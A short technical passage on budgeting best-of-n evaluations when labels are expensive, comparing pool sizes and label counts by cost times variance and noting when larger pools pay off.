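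Expensive labels also change the best pool size. Suppose one label costs as much as 100 answers. At n = 64, a pool of 64 needs only one label, so each prompt costs as much as 164 answers and gives an estimate with a variance of 1.25. Cost times variance is then 205. A pool of 128 with eight labels costs 928 and has a variance of 0.58, which gives a product of 542. For the same money, the smaller pools therefore give about 2.6 times less variance. Eight labels from one pool are worth only about three independent ones, while labels on different prompts are independent and also average out the differences between prompts. Using pools of 64 measures only best-of-64, however, and spending the same money this way takes between five and six times as many prompts. If no more prompts are available, the remaining money is better spent on larger pools and more labels for each one.
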